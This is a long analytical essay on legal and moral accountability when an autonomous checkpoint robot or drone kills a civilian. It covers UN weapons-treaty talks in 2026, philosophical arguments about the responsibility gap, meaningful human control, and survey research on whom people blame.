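| Test reports and past incidents | What the commander knew before sending the robot out |

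The robot's clock and the station's clock have to agree very closely. If the driver obeys the warning shot, the supervisor's screen shows him braking less than a fifth of a second after the supervisor has finished judging. If the clocks differ by more than that, the records could suggest that the supervisor saw the car braking and approved the shot anyway, which could make an unlucky supervisor look criminally careless.

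Logs can show that a picture was on the screen but not that the supervisor noticed it, so investigators still have to interview people promptly and separately. In the Jaloud case, the Dutch authorities took no precautions to stop the lieutenant from discussing events with other witnesses before his interview. They also withheld relevant documents from the judges, relied on an inadequate post-mortem report and lost metal fragments that had come from the body. A robot's logs could be lost in the same way, which is a reason to send a copy at once to someone outside the unit.

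The problem is harder when a drone destroys itself. Near Bakhmut the operators received no video, so they had no record of what the drones detected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that when jamming cuts off a drone, nobody may be able to verify its targets even after the strike. The unit can still record the launch, including the search area, the software version, the kinds of target and who gave the order. That record would show what people had set the drone to look for, though not why it hit a particular man.

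Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did because the module was unencrypted. Armies have good reasons to encrypt their drones, since an enemy who reads the code can find ways to fool them. If more do, outside investigators will depend on the state that launched the weapon for access to its files. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion article prompted by the attack, calls for international rules on incident reporting and forensic investigation. Such rules would need to cover access to software, which some governments want to protect.

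### The expert group's elements of September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument. The elements include a description of the weapons, a statement that the law of war applies to them, a requirement of "control and human judgment", and measures on risk reduction, responsibility and accountability. The group's chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them at a meeting the following week, which is recorded in an automatic transcript without official status, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

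The description depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. In a United Nations transcript of 4 September, in den Bosch explained that the description covers a system that chooses its targets from a class people have given it. Attacking a specific group that people have picked out, such as a particular military formation, is not enough. On that reading, the description would cover a drone looking for any propane tank and a robot set to shoot any car that does not brake.

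The wording on human control changed late in the talks. The draft of July 2026 required "human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to put "human" before both nouns, presumably because "control" alone could mean control by software. The final phrase puts "control" first, without "human" before it. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

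How much control the elements require is less clear. Italy took it to mean direct or indirect control. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. If limits set in advance can count as indirect control, even the unwatched shot might be compatible with the elements, as long as the commander had carefully chosen the place, hours and conditions for firing. Castellanos-Jankiewicz raises a similar concern about drones that lose their radio link, because only people's actions before the launch would then matter.

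The group's earlier drafts said that responsibility cannot pass to machines, and nobody in the talks seems to contest this principle. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the passage stating it in the March draft in its *Statement on Box V* (2026). The principle does not identify which person should answer for a death. France listed the practical implementation of accountability among the subjects that still needed work after September. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the final report for assigning no responsibility to the companies that build the systems.

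The July draft would have helped investigators. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Austria later complained that a few delegations had pushed through fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control. Turkey insisted that nothing in the report should oblige states to share source code or training data, which an outside inquiry might need.

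### The November decision

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements, finishing early the next morning. They gave the expert group two more years, until 2028, to develop an instrument. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the September elements had left the instrument's legal nature open and that the November decision did not settle it either. A News reports that the group is to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Until states adopt something binding, the driver's family has the same legal routes as before.

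The Red Cross wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to begin at once. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot predict well enough. Other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles. The Red Cross's working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. It also warns that weapons built to attack people could spread to police work, where force must be a last resort.

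The Red Cross proposal would rule out both the shot that no one stopped and the shot that no one was watching, because a commuter's car is not military by nature and the robot is aiming at its driver. It would also make state responsibility easier to establish, because using the robot in that way would itself be a breach and the family would not have to show that the army had taken too few precautions. To convict anyone, prosecutors would still have to prove the intent or carelessness that the relevant criminal law requires.

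Russia argues that existing law fully applies to these weapons and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form it takes. It also argues that these weapons could harm civilians less than other weapons do. The United States welcomed the September elements, including those on human judgement. It asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies, and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that in 2025 the United States had objected to the phrase then under discussion, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", because it was new and not a requirement of the law of war. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that both countries opposed binding rules in November.

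Supporters of a treaty think the talks have gone on long enough. Austria said in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate", but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

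Most of the convention's parties support negotiations, but the parties decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour, 70 of them among the convention's 128 parties. Its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames the consensus rule for years of stalemate. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, which decides by majority, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The supporters could try to write a treaty outside the convention, though India and South Africa have warned against splitting the talks. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, so it would not give a new claim to the families in Zaporizhzhia unless Russia joined, or to a driver shot at an American checkpoint unless the United States did.

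## The responsibility gap and the blamed supervisor

A state can owe a family compensation for a killing even if no individual is morally responsible for it, in the sense of deserving blame. Some philosophers think an autonomous weapon could kill people in ways for which nobody is morally responsible, and they call this a responsibility gap. Others worry more that people will fill the gap by blaming the person closest to the machine, who at the checkpoint is the supervisor.

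### Matthias and Sparrow

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with ordinary machines. An operator who follows the manual is responsible for what the machine does, because the manual makes its behaviour predictable. If the machine has a flaw, the manufacturer is responsible instead. An operator with less control bears less responsibility. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician.

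A machine that keeps learning during use can put its maker and its operator in a similar position. Matthias's example is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. If the lift runs on a neural network, nobody can read directly what it has learned.

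The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no error. It has reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Combined with Matthias's account of blame, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a death only if he or she had enough control over it and could foresee it.
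2. For some deaths that an autonomous weapon causes, nobody has both control and foresight.
3. Fighting justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths in a war, so a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible is impermissible.
4. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends premise 2 by considering each party that might be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, and they cannot predict what it will learn. The commander's orders influence the weapon but do not determine what it does. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would put a moral person at risk, just as sending a soldier does.

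He bases premise 3 on respect. He writes that killing people when nobody will accept responsibility for the decision treats them "like vermin". He also argues that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

Matthias does not draw Sparrow's conclusion. He considers it unrealistic to give up learning machines and wants morality and law to adapt to them. The case for prohibition therefore depends on premise 3, which is Sparrow's own.

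The checkpoint robot only partly fits the argument. If it follows written rules, someone chose the 80-metre line and can explain why, and Sparrow himself regards existing weapons as similar to long-range weapons that may go astray. If its detector learns from the cars it sees, the robot is closer to Matthias's lift, and might come to treat a loaded roof rack as a sign of hostility without anyone knowing. A commander can narrow the responsibility gap by not letting the detector learn after testing. Unlike Sparrow's aircraft, the robot would not choose its own ends.

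### The commander accepts a known risk

Armies prefer a reply that denies premise 2. A commander who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells will land off target, though not which ones, and is responsible when they do. Likewise, a commander who has read the robot's test results knows roughly how many innocent cars it will hit, even without knowing which ones.

Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he finds it peculiar for weapons that armies call "smart", since it treats a weapon's choice of target like a stray shell. If the weapon really does choose, he argues, the army is punishing the commander for a choice the commander did not control. Matthias would also reject the appeal to known rates. He says in a footnote that a statistic about how well most lifts perform does not settle who is responsible when one fails.

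Both answers require too much foresight. A drunk driver cannot predict whom he will hit, but people still blame him for the death because he had no right to impose the risk. Likewise, a commander needs to foresee the kind of harm and roughly how often it will happen, not who the victim will be. But this reply only narrows the responsibility gap, because it supports blame only when the risk was unjustified. If the commander had good reasons, tested the robot well and chose the road carefully, an innocent driver may still die with nobody to blame.

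### Responsibility along the chain

Control and foresight may also be spread among several people. At the checkpoint, an engineer might know that the radar registers braking late, while a lawyer approved the 80-metre line, the commander picked the road and the supervisor approved the shot. If each did part of the job badly, investigators have too many responsible people rather than too few.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to deserve blame. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around Uganda and made them fight, and Kony and his adult lieutenants are undoubtedly responsible for the killings those children carried out.

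Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps exist elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for his death. Kony's case is different because he armed the children. Giving a dangerous tool to someone who is not competent to use it is negligent, and a negligent person is responsible for the result.

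Kony is an extreme case, because he wanted unjust killings. The point about negligence does not depend on him, but it applies only when handing over the weapon was wrong. Giving a child a rifle is always wrong, but deploying a thoroughly tested robot may not be. Sparrow also observes that makers who disclose a weapon's limits pass responsibility to whoever deploys it. If the commander then lacks control over the weapon, nobody in the chain has kept responsibility.

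An army can prevent this only by deciding beforehand who must do what. The engineer would then be responsible for reporting the slow radar, and the commander for reading the report. It would be no improvement to divide the blame equally among five people after a death that none of them could have prevented.

### A tolerated failure rate

Simpson and Müller propose treating a weapon as engineers treat a bridge. A bridge has a tolerance level, which is how reliable it ought to be. If it collapses under a load it should have carried, the engineer or the inspector is probably to blame. Perhaps nobody is to blame if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, because building for that flood would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

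For some products, only a large number of cases can reveal a breach of the required standard. If a malaria drug should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000, a single hallucination doesn't prove a breach. Wrongful shootings by a robot would be similar. Public authorities would set the permitted rate, engineers would build the robot to meet it, and commanders would use the robot only in the conditions for which it was approved. Anyone who failed in one of these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths, but nobody would be to blame for deaths that did not result from such a failure.

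Simpson and Müller consider the remaining gap permissible as long as civilians face less risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human force, and that risk is as low as technology allows.

Even if robots made each encounter safer, they could still fail the first condition by letting an army guard many more places, because the total number of wrongful shootings might rise.

Reducing total deaths is not enough to justify a policy either. Simpson and Müller discuss a population of 20 million in which 40 people would normally die. One policy reduces the deaths to 11 but exposes a million people to five times their original risk. Another reduces the deaths only to 20 but halves the risk for everyone. They object to the first policy because they think precautions must be justifiable to each person at risk.

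The same could happen at the checkpoint. In this invented example, 10,000 of a million innocent drivers cannot see or hear the warnings well.

| Drivers | Guards wrongly shoot | Robot wrongly shoots |
|---|---|---|
| 990,000 who notice warnings normally | 150 (1 in 6,600) | 50 (1 in 19,800) |
| 10,000 who do not | 50 (1 in 200) | 100 (1 in 100) |
| All | 200 | 150 |

The robot reduces wrongful shootings by a quarter but doubles the risk for people like the old man with cataracts. A regulator who set one limit on the rate of wrongful shootings for all drivers would approve it, so the standard would need a separate limit for drivers who are likely to miss the warnings.

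Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons that by their nature leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause, and compares them to anti-personnel mines, with which nobody decides who dies. He could say that a tolerated rate of such deaths makes this lack of responsibility a policy, because the regulator decides how many innocent drivers may die and nobody decides which ones.

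Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to robots, as they did to artillery, and to stop seeing a killing by one as especially disrespectful. Sparrow concedes part of this in his later paper, *Robots and respect*, where he says that the strongest version of the objection depends on regarding the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a means by which people kill, what counts as respect is largely a matter of convention. He still thinks the objection is strong enough to justify a ban.

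### Whether a gap makes a weapon wrong

Another group of critics denies premise 3 because checkpoints staffed by humans leave responsibility gaps too. If the soldiers who killed the man with cataracts made an honest and reasonable mistake, and nobody above them was careless, then nobody deserved blame. A rule against every practice that leaves nobody to blame for some deaths would also forbid escalation of force by soldiers. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply to Sparrow and others, goes further, contending that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

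Sparrow's best answer is that the family can still question a soldier who has an excuse. The soldier can say what he saw and why he fired, and an inquiry can then decide whether the excuse holds. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes answerability (being in a position to explain a decision) from being a fair target for blame. Relatives can have a strong claim to an explanation even when nobody deserves punishment.

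If an unwatched robot kills the driver, the commander can explain why it was there and what its rules were. If those rules were written, the commander can also explain the shot itself, because the log shows that the car had not braked two seconds after the warning shot. But perhaps nobody can explain why a learned detector selected this car. Premise 3 is therefore more persuasive against weapons whose choices nobody can explain than against every weapon that fires without approval.

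Victims can be compensated even when no one is to blame. Simpson and Müller accept that a drug company may owe money to someone harmed by a side effect, even if it was right to sell the drug. Matthias points out that society already shares the cost of some blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. An army could pay the driver's family on the same basis, though the payment would not give them an explanation of his death.

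### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments often say that weapons must stay under "meaningful human control", a phrase that entered the debate without a precise definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer one with two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
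- **Tracing:** people can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use. As Kozlovski explains, that person must understand what the system can do and recognise that he or she is responsible for it.

The conditions adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their view, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version, a machine carries out part of that process. They stress that being in the loop is not enough, because a person can press a button without enough information or the capacity to respond well.

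The checkpoint rules pass the tracking test in some cases. People have a strong reason not to shoot a driver who is obeying, and the robot responds to that reason by checking for braking before every shot. But if a driver understands the warning at 100 metres and has not yet braked at 80, the robot cannot detect that the driver has understood, which is the most important fact. It also cannot tell that an old man has poor eyesight. Human guards often miss the same facts, so tracking has to be a matter of degree, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify in their summary how much is enough.

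Kozlovski adds the difficulty that the reasons may not favour a single action. At the checkpoint, starting the last rung at 80 metres gives the guards more protection, while starting it at 50 gives slow drivers more. Someone can weigh these reasons properly and still find no single correct distance, but the robot needs a number. Tracing would then have to lead to the person who picked the number, who should defend it as a choice, not present it as a calculation.

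A supervisor with 2.8 seconds' notice fails the tracing test, even if the army's procedure names that supervisor. A commander who has studied the robot's errors, set its limits and accepted responsibility for them may pass, even if nobody is watching when the robot fires. A robot with a human on the loop could therefore be under less meaningful control than one with no supervisor. Critics of autonomous weapons may conclude from this that the definition is too lenient, but it does prevent an army from meeting the requirement merely by putting someone in front of a screen.

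### Advance control directives

If the supervisor has too little time, the commander could make more of the decisions earlier. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" before deploying an autonomous system. These are modelled on advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

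The commander would first work through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They could slow down fast events, such as the car's 15-second approach, and examine each decision. The directive would then record what the system can do, where it may operate, what it may do there, which risks the commander accepts and who is responsible for each function. A directive for the checkpoint might include these entries:

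| Entry | At the checkpoint | An event that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Dry road, clear view for 370 metres | A dust storm starts as a car approaches |
| Permissions | Robot may hail and use its light without asking | A crowd mistakes the hail for an order to run |
| Accepted risk | Last rung begins at 80 metres | Roadworks delay drivers' view of the light |
| Responsibilities | One supervisor judges each request | Two robots raise alarms together |

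Such a document would help establish foresight, because a commander who had signed a directive stating the expected number of wrongful shootings could not later claim to have been unaware of the risk. It would also give relatives and investigators someone to question. Devitt adds that a commander who received only partial information could not have made a free decision and would not be morally responsible for it. The staff who withheld the information would then bear more responsibility.

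Devitt cites a 2020 review by Morrison for a "wealth of evidence" that medical care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, although they have helped some patients, including people with dementia. Patients' conditions change quickly, and conversations held beforehand rarely cover what happens. Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to a narrower set of situations, and that the machine will not revise what the commander authorised.

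That reliability is a drawback when the situation has changed. In a hospital, a relative or doctor can interpret the directive, but a robot without a radio link has only the text. The directive should therefore tell the robot to hold fire in any situation it does not cover, which again requires the robot to recognise such a situation.

Consent is a bigger difference, because patients accept risks to their own bodies, while a commander accepts risks on behalf of drivers who have never heard of the directive. Devitt points out that commanders also risk legal consequences and moral injury (lasting distress at having done wrong), which may make them careful, but the drivers still have not consented.

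At the checkpoint, a directive is most useful for the lower rungs and for prohibitions. For deadly force, it can show that the commander knowingly accepted an error rate, but not that anyone judged the commuter to be a threat. Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified in some case, a directive should explain why. She does not recommend any particular weapon.

### The moral crumple zone

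Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares a person blamed for an automated system's failure to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The person had little control over what happened, but blaming them protects the rest of the system.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to believe it had closed. Many accounts have nonetheless blamed the accident on operator error.

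Devitt argues that soldiers in the same position can become "cooked apples", sane and well-meaning people whose role in a complex system has become so small that they have lost control and awareness of the situation. She adds this type to two that military ethics already has: "bad apples", who know the rules and break them, and "mad apples", who can no longer tell what they ought to do. She argues that cooked apples are not responsible for what follows.

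It can be hard to tell whether a blamed supervisor is a crumple zone or really failed. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone. American accident investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

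The driver was partly to blame, but Uber had given one person the dull task of watching a machine that usually worked, so a lapse was predictable. Blaming only the driver ignores how Uber's arrangement of the job contributed to that lapse.

### What a supervisor with 2.8 seconds can answer for

Suppose the robot announces at 150 metres that it will fire at 80, the supervisor does not stop it, and the driver, a commuter, dies. This notice leaves the supervisor only a third of a second for judgement, so nobody can fairly blame them for misjudging the driver.

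An army should not blame supervisors for being too slow to stop a shot when it could have made the robot wait for approval. It might argue that a third of a second is enough to press stop by reflex, and order supervisors to stop every shot unless they already had reason to think the driver hostile. But a robot that held its fire until someone approved would do the same thing without depending on anyone's reflexes, so the army would have chosen the more dangerous arrangement.

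The supervisor can still fairly be held responsible for being at the screen, staying sober and awake, and giving an honest account afterwards. A supervisor who had seen in earlier alarms that the notice was too short, and could have reported it safely, can also be held responsible for not doing so. The person who set the announcement at 150 metres instead of 215 bears more responsibility than the supervisor.

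The conditions for fair blame follow from Matthias's account of responsibility. He holds that people must know the relevant facts, be free to form a decision and have a real alternative. For a supervisor, that comes to five requirements:

| Condition | Why blame depends on it | Test at the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A decision that arrives too late changes nothing | The request comes when the car is at least 215 metres away, and no other request is waiting |
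| Information | People cannot act on facts they do not have | The supervisor sees live video, the car's speed and which warnings the robot has given |
| Authority | Without the power to stop the shot, there is no alternative | A refusal takes effect at once, without the commander's agreement |
| Training | People must understand how the machine fails | The supervisor has practised with late brakers and false alarms |
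| Freedom to refuse | A coerced decision is not the supervisor's own | Refusing a shot, or reporting the robot as unfit, brings no punishment |

The last condition is the hardest for an army to accept, because armies depend on obedience. An army can meet it without letting supervisors ignore whatever orders they dislike. For example, a commander could state in writing that a supervisor may refuse any single request for deadly force, and that refusals will not count in performance reviews.

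All five conditions must be met before someone can be blamed, but an unmet condition does not excuse a person who caused it to be unmet, such as a supervisor who left their post. Meeting all five does not prove guilt, because a well-trained person with enough time can still make a reasonable mistake.

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado met the conditions of time and authority, but not those of information and training. Both failures began with people outside the crew.

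### Whom people actually blame

Courts, commanders and the public may not apply such conditions. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2019) gave survey participants a military dilemma in which a missile strike on a terrorist compound might kill a child, but calling it off might allow a terrorist attack. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system.

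Of the participants, 72 per cent were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, but only 51 per cent about the drone. Those who were comfortable held the machines and the pilot to the same standard, and more than 80 per cent said that the strike should go ahead. But they blamed the pilot more for calling off the strike than for launching it, and did not do so with the machines. The researchers suggest that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command that has approved the strike.

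If that applies to checkpoints, supervisors may expect more blame for refusing a robot's request than for approving it, which makes a protected right to refuse more important. However, the scenario was a hard choice between two known dangers, not a case of mistaken identity. The comparison also leaves out nearly half of the people asked about the drone, because they were not comfortable judging it.

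In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) gave participants in the United States, Japan and Germany Sparrow's own example of a weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon itself responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. This is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, and it would benefit a careless commander.

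In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars that had killed a pedestrian while a person and a computer shared control. When only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

This is closer to the shooting at the checkpoint, where the robot misjudges the commuter and the supervisor fails to stop it. People may put little blame on the robot and its makers if they count the supervisor's silence as a second mistake, but they may see only one mistake if they understand that the order to stop could not have arrived in time. Their judgement could depend on how an investigator describes the events.

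In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024) used a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans to test three possible reasons for public opposition to autonomous weapons: accidents, the difficulty of assigning responsibility, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people thought the weapons were more prone to error than human-operated systems, and there was limited evidence that dignity mattered. These results put the public closer to Simpson and Müller, who ask whether civilians face less risk, than to Sparrow. But the public could be wrong, and whether people approve of a weapon is a different question from who deserves blame for a particular death.

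None of these experiments varied how many seconds the human had. A study closer to the checkpoint case would give all participants the same account of the commuter's death, but the supervisor would have 2.8 seconds in one version and 5.5 in the other. If participants blamed the supervisor equally in both, boards of inquiry would have good reason to hear about the victim only after deciding what the supervisor could have done in the time available.
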